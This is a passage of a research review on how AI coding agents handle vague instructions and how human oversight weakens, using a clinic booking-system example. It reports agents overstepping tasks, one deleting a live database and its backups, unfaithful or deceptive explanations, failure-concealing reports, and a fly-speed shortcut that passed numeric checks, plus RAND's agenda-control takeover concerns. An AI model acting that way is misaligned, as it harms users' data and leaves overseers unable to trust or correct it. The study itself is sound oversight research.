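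DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs. Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a report instead. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask the user a question. If so, whether a user is asked about an open choice depends partly on which program she uses.

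When the instructions identified the target precisely and the agents went ahead, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest description of the target, this fell to 8.6%. Depending on the set-up, agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The prompts were designed to be vague, so these rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

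In the finding most relevant to cascades, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when an error would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have reached a shared or live system. A pause is worth most before a step that is hard to reverse, as explained in the discussion of quasi-option value, but these agents were hardly more cautious before such steps.

The agents asked more often as the target became less certain. An agent that finds several old files can ask which one to delete because it can see the candidates. But when the intended action was at its vaguest, Haiku 4.5 inside Claude Code asked 49.6% of the time, down from 63.1% at the previous level of vagueness. The clinic manager's request was clear, but it left out an important question and offered no list of candidates. These tests provide little evidence of how often an agent would notice that omission.

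The newest models do better at building software, but they still depend heavily on being told what the client wants. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real commissions on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Agents received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as they chose, and then wrote the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. The results without questions exaggerate the problem a little, because the tests require particular inputs and outputs that no agent could have guessed. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, at 67% after asking questions, but it had also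 helped to construct the tasks.

Li and colleagues instructed every agent to ask, so their results measure how well agents ask but not whether they would have asked unprompted. *CONTRA* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini on programming problems with missing requirements, and reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. This conclusion favors the rival method the paper proposes, but it agrees with the other results.

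Newer agents may well ask more questions than older ones did. When the prompt mildly invited questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask a needed question about half as often as Sonnet 3.5, and Haiku 4.5 asked in about four runs in ten, while Haiku 3.5 had asked about almost none of the short reports. The tasks and prompts differ too much to establish a trend, and models released in 2026 still sometimes fail to ask when they should.

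### What agents choose by default

An agent that doesn't ask has to pick something, and its picks are fairly predictable. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no product, using three models and four types of real code project. They sorted the answers into 20 categories. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which publishes the results by category, Claude Code picked the payment service Stripe in 91.4% of 70 answers about payments. It picked GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code automatically, in 93.8% of 162 answers in that category. Both reached 100% in Amplifying's follow-up on a newer model, *What Fable Actually Chooses*.

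Two clinics that asked for online payments would therefore very probably get the same provider. An experienced developer might recommend Stripe too, so it isn't necessarily a bad choice. Amplifying writes partly for companies that want agents to pick their products, and its studies have not been peer reviewed. But academic work on older models shows a similar pattern. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries (packages of ready-made code) across hundreds of varied Python tasks.

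In the follow-up, the most common pick changed with the project's existing technology in 13 of the 20 categories. The agent may have chosen that technology too. According to Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, an agent asked for a starter app picks a framework, a database, a login system, a test program and a hosting company. A user who leaves the framework open therefore also influences, without knowing it, which products the agent favours in other categories. The evidence that one choice leads to the next is indirect, because Amplifying compared separate projects rather than following one from start to finish, but it is some of the best available.

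Agents increasingly write their own components instead of using existing products. Custom code made up 21.4% of Claude Fable's picks, up from 11% two model generations earlier. Fable built 16 caches (temporary stores that speed up a program) by hand and left a note with each one naming an existing product, Redis, as a replacement, so an agent can record the alternative it passed over. A similar note beside the patient table would have helped whoever later had to repair it, provided the agent had recognised that there was an alternative.

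These studies count products, but the patient identifier is a design choice that involves no product. The agents studied also answered open questions, such as which tool to use, whereas in ordinary work the user may never see a recommendation. According to Amplifying, an agent told to add a database installs the package, sets up the connection and commits the code. The next step of the loop can then depend on that code.

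### Whether assumptions survive new information

Asking questions at the start doesn't reveal every requirement. In the real client conversations that Li and colleagues based their tasks on, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the opening request emerged after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that has already produced something by then has to revise it.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well language models handle instructions that arrive incomplete. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One instruction is an arithmetic problem in which Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long Jay will take to be ready and gives the details later. A model that answers before the user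 mentions the melting will say three hours, and must then change its answer to five.

The tests covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their average performance was 39% lower than when they received it all at once. The wording of the pieces explained little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as high as they did with the original wording. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. On the same instruction, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points out of 100. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their own earlier answers. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1,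 did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing persistence itself. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user restated every piece in a single message and let the model try once more. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message at the start. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points seems to come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts.

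However, the simulated user in these conversations only added details and never told the model that it was wrong, so the model had to work out that the details conflicted with its earlier answer. A person who says that two relatives have ended up in one record gives a much clearer signal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did see one model ignore help that it had requested. Even after learning which files to change, Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code again, and it solved slightly fewer problems than it did without that information.

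It is uncertain whether the effect has shrunk since 2025. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that it exists but dispute its cause, attributing it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. They report a method that greatly reduces the effect across several models. This suggests that the problem is fixable, but it doesn't show how large it is in the leading models of late 2026.

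Li and colleagues report a hopeful result. After questioning the client, their nine models gave wrong answers about only 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements the client had fully explained. But the models wrote no software until they had finished asking questions, so they had no early draft to stick with. The clinic's agent, by contrast, would already have had a working database by the time anybody mentioned shared phones.

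### Whether errors lead to more errors

Mistakes matter more in long tasks even if each one is independent of the last. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. They then test whether errors are independent.

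The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired short English words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it was given a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models performed the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model in the initial test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error.

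To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the prompt with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

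The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents run on reasoning models, so the strong version of the effect may no longer apply to tasks like this one. However, Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning caused failures in more realistic agent tests, including web shopping, and they warn that their sums omit much of what makes real work difficult. Their main task also gives no credit to a model that corrects an earlier mistake.

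A wrong total could not mislead the reasoning models, because their reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier work in this way, since the parts of a system have to fit together.

The mobile number was also not an error of the kind Sinha and colleagues injected. Self-conditioning could make a cascade worse by adding errors, but the clinic's cascade did not depend on any.

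### Free restarts

In most of these experiments, anyone could start again with almost no effort. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user could have pasted all the pieces into a new conversation and recovered 95% of the original performance. Ji and colleagues ran a script that rebuilt the computer system before every run, so a deleted file was restored for the next one. A persistent assumption in such a test takes up a few minutes of the user's time, but it doesn't yet mean that the user has lost an option.

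Outside a test, the same behaviour can do much more damage. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test version of the system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it. The damage at the clinic is slower. If the manager started a new conversation, the new agent would not be committed to using mobile numbers, but it would open the same database and find the histories already merged.

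The simulated users were also unusually helpful, because each held a complete set of requirements and could answer at once from the missing text. The clinic manager had never considered shared phones, and if the agent had asked her which field should be the primary key, she might have told it to use whatever was normal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when DeepSeek-v2 asked about technical details that users often wouldn't know.

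Two other benchmarks that Li and colleagues describe, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact, let the simulated user give feedback while the agent is building. This is closer to the clinic, because code already exists when a new requirement arrives. However, they mainly score whether the agent eventually meets the user's goals, not how much work that took.

To test directly whether assumptions become harder to correct over time, researchers could reveal the same missing requirement at different points in one project, perhaps after the database is built, after the reception screen is built and after a month of simulated use. They would record the time, money and data lost in meeting it each time. If these losses barely rose, the assumptions in these experiments would be a nuisance that users could correct whenever they noticed them. If the losses rose steeply, how soon the person in charge could notice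 the assumptions would matter a great deal.

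## What the person in charge can still understand

To catch the problem with mobile numbers before launch, the clinic manager needed to know what the agent had done, why, and which outcomes this had ruled out. She could have known that the agent identified patients by mobile number because almost everyone has one, and still approved the launch. She would have had a reason to stop only if she also knew how this would affect relatives who share a phone.

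### What logs and stated reasoning leave out

A log is a good record of what an agent did. The harness that runs the model's commands can log each one and its result, so the log doesn't depend on the model's own account. A developer could search the clinic's log and find the line that made the mobile number the identifier.

Reading an agent system's whole log is hard. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a group of five cooperating agents, a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a 7,230-word log. Passi and Singh add that even with such a log, users often can't work out why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy partway through.

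People who want to know why an agent acted usually rely on the model's stated reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and users can also ask for an explanation afterwards, but either text may omit what actually drove the action. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint that changes a model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Passi and Singh, citing studies from 2025, describe such explanations as often inaccurate, incomplete or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures.

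None of this gives a rate for the leading agents of late 2026. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who estimated that 10% of explanations were wrong and found that they sounded just as confident as the right ones. That is one person's impression from the summer of 2025, but a user who can't tell the wrong explanations from the right ones has to doubt all of them.

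Better explanations would still not have told the manager about families who share a phone. Suppose the agent's stated reasoning was faithful, and it chose the mobile number because nearly every patient has one. The explanation would not have included relatives, because the agent never considered them. Stated reasoning can cover only the options the model weighed. If the agent had considered a separate record number and rejected it as more complicated, the manager would have learned that an alternative existed, but not what rejecting it meant for a father and daughter with one phone. Someone could see that only by combining a line in the log with what the receptionist knew about local families.

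### A right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and their published examples come from notes taken between October and December 2025. A team of biologists and computer scientists there gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, then examines the outputs, logs and failures. The research institute Data & Society published the study in July 2026.

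In one task, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies to compare their speed with a light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, and its results fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer.

When the team reviewed how the agent had reached those results, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. Instead, it had used one fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

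Nobody could have found this by checking the numbers, because they were fine. With another batch of flies, the same shortcut might have given a badly wrong answer. The clinic manager's test had the same weakness. She booked and cancelled a visit as one patient with one phone, and a system with separate record numbers would have behaved identically.

Ryo had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't require a log, but the person doing it has to know how flies walk.

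This kind of check also misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The check catches only the mistakes somebody thought of when choosing it, and at the clinic nobody had thought of shared phones.

Passi and Singh report cases from a close study of one team, so their work can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The laboratory is also close to a best case for supervision, because the team's job was to examine agents and its members already knew the correct procedure for each task. The clinic manager had other work to do and no correct design to compare with the agent's.

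### Reading the plan instead of the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers worked at Microsoft. So did 12 of the developers, because people at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run.

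They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They did most of their supervision beforehand, when they set limits and drafted plans with the agent, and afterwards, when they reviewed the result. They relied on shortcuts to get through the reviews. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, and judged the work largely by the plan's quality. One reported looking at the plan and the final result and not caring what happened in between.

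This works only if the agent follows its plan. Another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere, which left the project inconsistent.

The plan must also include the decisions that matter. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents' plans covered where to edit much more fully than constraints and checks. Even if the clinic's agent had followed its list of subtasks exactly, the manager could have read an accurate plan and still not known about the choice of identifier.

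Some developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That condition is hard to meet, because somebody would have had to write a test in which two patients share a phone, and anyone who thought of that test would already have found the problem.

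The developers also skimmed summaries, and they tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Others were much stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved.

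Not having written the code also slowed later changes. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organised. That time is part of the effort of reversing the agent's decisions, because a person must understand what a change affects before judging it.

Other experienced users share this concern. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to vary how much a coding agent does on its own, includes a survey of 21 users, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. The survey doesn't show whether their understanding had declined.

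Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find supervision even harder, which seems likely, although they didn't interview any. The developers they studied also gave agents fairly small tasks, so each task involved fewer unnoticed decisions. By contrast, the clinic manager handed over a whole system at once and could not read the code.

### What practice preserves

A person's ability to supervise can change from one project to the next. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge identified an "irony of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when something goes wrong, but people stay able to step in by doing that routine work. As the system does more, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is currently happening, so she is less prepared to step in when she is needed.

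Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in a position paper of August 2026, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires knowing the task, keeping track of what the agent is doing and being ready to question it. Long use of AI gives people less practice at all three. If the system seldom needs correcting, their attention drifts, and they begin to approve requests without reading them closely. People who use an agent for a task from the start may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train new models partly on the reactions of users who have become worse at spotting mistakes.

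Studies link AI use to weaker critical thinking, and early evidence suggests reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) after they had routinely used it.

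Most of these studies concern people who used AI to help with a task, and few concern people who supervised an agent for months. The difference matters because reviewing is a separate skill, and someone who reviews agents' code all day might get better at it. The evidence supports the claim that relying on AI can weaken a person's ability to do the work, but the claim that supervising weakens the ability to supervise goes beyond this evidence. Samir Passi co-wrote the laboratory study, the developer interviews and this position paper, so they do not confirm one another independently.

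The knowledge at risk was the receptionist's, since the clinic manager had never known how to design a database. Someone who books every visit by hand learns which families share a phone. After a year of automatic booking, the receptionist might no longer know this, and a new one might never learn it. If the clinic then commissioned a second system and the agent asked about shared phones, nobody would be able to answer.

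### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model this concern mathematically in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A person faces a long series of similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI system. The model tracks the person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks delegated, p, both between 0 and 1. A skill of 1 is the best performance a person working alone can expect to reach. The AI's skill is fixed at θ_a.

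Skill changes according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the person does alone and with the room left for improvement. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill the person has. Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning.

Delegation changes according to

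dp/dt = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²].

The term (1 − θ)² measures how far the person's own work falls short, and (1 − θ_a)² measures the same for the AI. The person delegates more when the AI does better than she does, and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the person always delegates the same share p of her tasks. Her skill then settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, delegating 20% of her tasks leaves her with a skill of about 0.67. She loses some skill by delegating, but the loss is limited.

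If she adjusts her delegation to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one, she reaches full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. A curve divides the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. It passes through an unstable balance point at

θ = θ_a, p = (1 − θ_a)/(1 − θ_a + Δθ_a).

The curve rises with skill, so a skilled person can delegate more than a beginner and still end up doing the work herself. Near the curve, a small difference in skill or early habits decides the outcome, which is why Huang and Vishnoi call the process path-dependent.

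With Δ = 2, κ = 3 and an AI skill of 0.5, the balance point is at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. A person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of her tasks starts below the curve. She slowly improves, sees that her own work is better than the AI's, and eventually stops delegating.

If the same person gets a better AI, with a skill of 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of about 11%. The curve rises with skill, so her limit at a skill of 0.5 is at most 11%, and the 20% she delegates is now above it. At first she improves as fast as before. But the AI's work is clearly better than hers, so she delegates more, and once she delegates about 30% of her tasks, she forgets faster than she learns. As her skill falls, the AI looks even better, and she ends up delegating everything.

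Huang and Vishnoi prove that this holds generally. A more capable AI never raises the curve, and it enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill. They also prove that a person who starts less skilled than the AI performs better with it at first, but eventually performs worse than if she had never used it. In their simulations, the period of apparent benefit can grow sharply with the AI's skill.

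The long-run loss depends heavily on the assumption that a person who practises alone eventually reaches full skill and overtakes any AI with a skill below 1. The comparison is too pessimistic for a task that an AI system already does better than people ever will. The fall to zero skill is also an extreme case. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn by studying the AI's output, the low-skill outcome moved above zero but did not disappear.

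They also considered people who misjudge how good the AI is, and found that overestimating it enlarged the region that leads to low skill. A responsibility cascade could easily lead people to overestimate the AI, because the results look good until the drawbacks appear. The clinic manager, for example, saw only successful bookings for several weeks after launch.

The equations describe a possible mechanism. Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted them to people's behaviour, but they explain how researchers could. Researchers would record which tasks each person delegates and how well each task turns out, score the AI working alone on comparable tasks, and give people randomly chosen tasks to do without help. They could then estimate Δ and κ, draw the dividing curve, and check whether people who start on opposite sides of it diverge.

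To be useful for studying supervision, the unaided tasks would also have to measure whether people can recognise what a design would rule out. In the model, skill means being able to do the work. The clinic manager needed to recognise the design's consequences, an ability that might decline faster or slower than the ability to build the system. Researchers could test this by showing people an agent's early decisions and asking what would later be hard to change, then repeating the test after six months of regular use.

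### Options that never reach the decision-maker

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study a similar loss in groups in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. They add AI systems to the groups and track how many people and how many AI systems belong to these coalitions over time.

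In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose control. An organisation can automate them out of a decision. It can let AI systems become, in effect, members of the deciding group. Or an AI system can have no vote but determine which options people see, which Boudreaux calls agenda control. He considers agenda control the hardest to notice, because people never learn about the options the system left out.

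The clinic is a small example of agenda control. The agent had no vote on the launch, but it never showed the manager a version with separate records. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to track how many people are in their decisive coalitions. Doing so would reveal the first two changes but not agenda control, because anyone counting at the clinic would have found one human in full charge. To detect agenda control, somebody would also have to ask where the options came from and what was missing.

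Boudreaux gives several reasons why such a loss might be permanent. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the expertise to take over, and removing the systems from many connected decisions would be expensive. The last two reasons also apply to the clinic's database. But Moon and Boudreaux's work is a formal model and doesn't measure how much of this has already happened.

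Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured something related in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users' beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality or with what the users themselves want. From the rates they found, they estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (roughly one in 1,300) with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 300,000 (one in 330) with a severely vulnerable user. Such vulnerability is a warning sign, not itself a loss of control. Conversations in which the harm had visibly happened were rarer still.

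Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk by this measure. That is reassuring about one kind of harm, but the clinic manager's problem was a missing fact. She held no false belief about her patients that a reader of the conversation could have identified, and a conversation in which an agent chose the mobile number without mentioning it would look harmless. Sharma and colleagues studied chats on Claude.ai, so we can infer little from their rates about what a long-running agent's decisions rule out. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users tended to rate the disempowering conversations favourably, so satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal the problem either.

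### When not knowing does no harm

People have always handed over work that they don't need to understand. Psychologists call using outside aids for mental work cognitive offloading, and it can free attention for things that matter more. Someone who does worse after an AI system is taken away may have lost competence, or may just be missing a useful tool, as a carpenter works more slowly without a saw. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make this distinction, which many warnings about lost skill overlook.

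The reviewed studies found mixed effects of AI help on people's later unaided work. In one study, students with unrestricted AI help did much better in mathematics practice and then worse on their own, although the later drop is statistically fragile. Students with an AI tutor designed to guide them had large gains in practice and no detectable difference afterwards. In another study, people who practised writing with AI later wrote better without it. Medical trainees who had received AI advice later repeated the AI's systematic errors when deciding unaided, but they were slightly more accurate on cases that the AI had judged correctly.

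People who used a language model for logic problems scored higher but remained poor judges of how well they had done. A supervisor with the same difficulty might not know when to look more closely at an agent's work.

Using AI can also widen a person's options. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that he can now build applications and simulations he never expected to be able to make, and that his agency has grown in this respect. The clinic manager got a working booking system that she might not have been able to afford from a software company. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed let an agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. The developer chose not to understand that code and had little reason to regret it, since nobody would build on the prototypes.

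Losing a skill therefore doesn't harm supervision if the supervisor doesn't need that skill. The clinic manager needs to know who counts as one patient, who might be harmed by a mix-up, and which parts of the system would be expensive to change. She could hand over all of the programming and keep this knowledge. She doesn't need to know how to write a login page or arrange a database, and most managers didn't need to before there were agents either.

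It is often hard to tell in advance which knowledge belongs in which group. While the agent was building the database, the receptionist's knowledge of local families seemed irrelevant to the software.

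## What approval does when decisions outnumber reviewers

The clinic manager gave a single approval for a finished system, but a company that runs many coding agents needs approvals all day, because somebody has to sign off on each change the agents produce. In January 2026, Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar examined this arrangement in *The Responsibility Vacuum* and concluded that above a certain volume of changes, the person who signs can no longer understand what she is signing, even if everyone follows the rules and all the software works.

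### Authority without capacity

In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, a person has authority over a decision if she has the formal right to trigger it, the result is irreversible or binding, and her organisation recognises her as the decision-maker. She can have authority without understanding the decision. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision rests on, what it changes and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Besides expertise, this requires time, attention and access to the original material, such as the code and not only a summary.

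A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has happened and nobody had both:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)).

Here E stands for each person or system involved. The clinic's launch meets the definition because the manager had authority but not capacity, and the receptionist, who knew about the shared phones, had no say in the launch.

Under this strict definition, there is a vacuum if a minister signs a bridge contract that only her engineers understand, although governments routinely work this way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use a looser standard for AI research teams. They don't expect any one person to be able to explain a whole piece of work, but they expect the people responsible to understand all its key aspects between them.

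G is the number of decisions that need approval each hour, and H is the number that one reviewer can properly understand in an hour. If a proper review takes 6 minutes, H is 10. At 40 decisions an hour, the reviewer has an average of 90 seconds for each. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that review breaks down once G exceeds a threshold, τH. The time for each decision is then less than the minimum needed to understand it, and the reviewer approves based on signals such as a green tick. They call this ritual review. The multiplier τ depends on the reviewer, the tools and the difficulty of the decisions. If this reviewer can still grasp the essentials in 3 minutes, τ is 2 and the threshold is 20 decisions an hour.

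The argument assumes that agents can always outproduce a fixed number of reviewers and that the organisation prefers speed to depth. It also assumes that a person must approve every decision separately and that nobody answers for a whole batch. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong.

Even with these assumptions, a sudden collapse isn't inevitable, because a reviewer can divide her time unevenly. With 40 decisions in an hour, she could spend 30 seconds on each of 33 and 6 minutes on each of the other seven. If those seven are the hardest to undo, she keeps much of the benefit of review. But choosing them is difficult, because a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on the clinic's patient table would have seen an ordinary line of code.

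The clinic manager's case also shows that a responsibility vacuum can occur without a high rate of approvals. She had one decision to approve and as much time as she wanted to consider it, but that decision included every choice the agent had made, and she could express almost no judgment about any of them with a yes or no.

### Whether more checks help

Software teams often respond to failures by adding automated checks that run on every proposed change. These checks can show that the program builds and passes its existing tests, but not that the tests cover what matters or that anyone wanted the change.

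Romanchuk and Bondar claim that adding checks can widen the gap between approving and understanding. Reading a green tick takes a second and reading the code takes minutes, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time relies more on the ticks. Colleagues come to expect quick approvals, fewer people open the code, and H itself falls. After a failure, the reviewer explains that the checks had passed, and no one can find a person who both approved the change and understood it. Some of those checks may have relied on the agent's own report that it had run the tests, and the program coordinating the agents may have confirmed only that the agent said it had finished.

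They offer no measurements for any of this. Their examples are schematic, and they say their conclusion needs only that the threshold exists, whatever its value. For any fixed H, some larger G would overwhelm it, but a particular company can't tell from this whether it is anywhere near that point.

The claim about checks also assumes that they add no understanding. If they take over half of the 6-minute review, H doubles to 20, and 40 decisions an hour are twice what the reviewer can handle instead of four times. A check can also inform the reviewer directly. A test with two patients on one phone would have shown the clinic manager everything she needed to know, if anyone had thought to write it. So checks can raise or lower H, depending on what they report and whether people keep reading the code.

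Reviewers' effort can also vary, even when they have the same amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the measurements the argument lacks. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

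| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the company labelled about 90% of the pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything.

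This supports the assumption that H is roughly fixed, since commented reviews per person hardly changed while the load doubled. There is less evidence of the predicted collapse. Volume tripled and the share of pull requests with a human comment fell by nearly half, so the total number with comments must have risen by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. That looks more like people rationing a limited amount of careful review than giving it up. Comments are an imperfect measure, though, because a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, or can comment only on a typo.

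Human review declined as AI review spread, which fits the claim about automated checks, but the volume of work to review was also rising. He and colleagues say the company automated review because people couldn't keep up. To separate the two causes, a company would have to add automated checks while holding the volume steady.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat despite a six-point drop, and reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as a share of the total. They caution that these quality measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Reverts are especially weak evidence about a responsibility cascade, because people mostly revert changes that soon break something. If the clinic had patched around its patient identifier or rebuilt it, neither repair would have counted as a revert.

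Reviewers don't ignore code just because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. These results can all be true because the projects and types of work differ.

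Reading the code may already be unusual at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Approval fatigue

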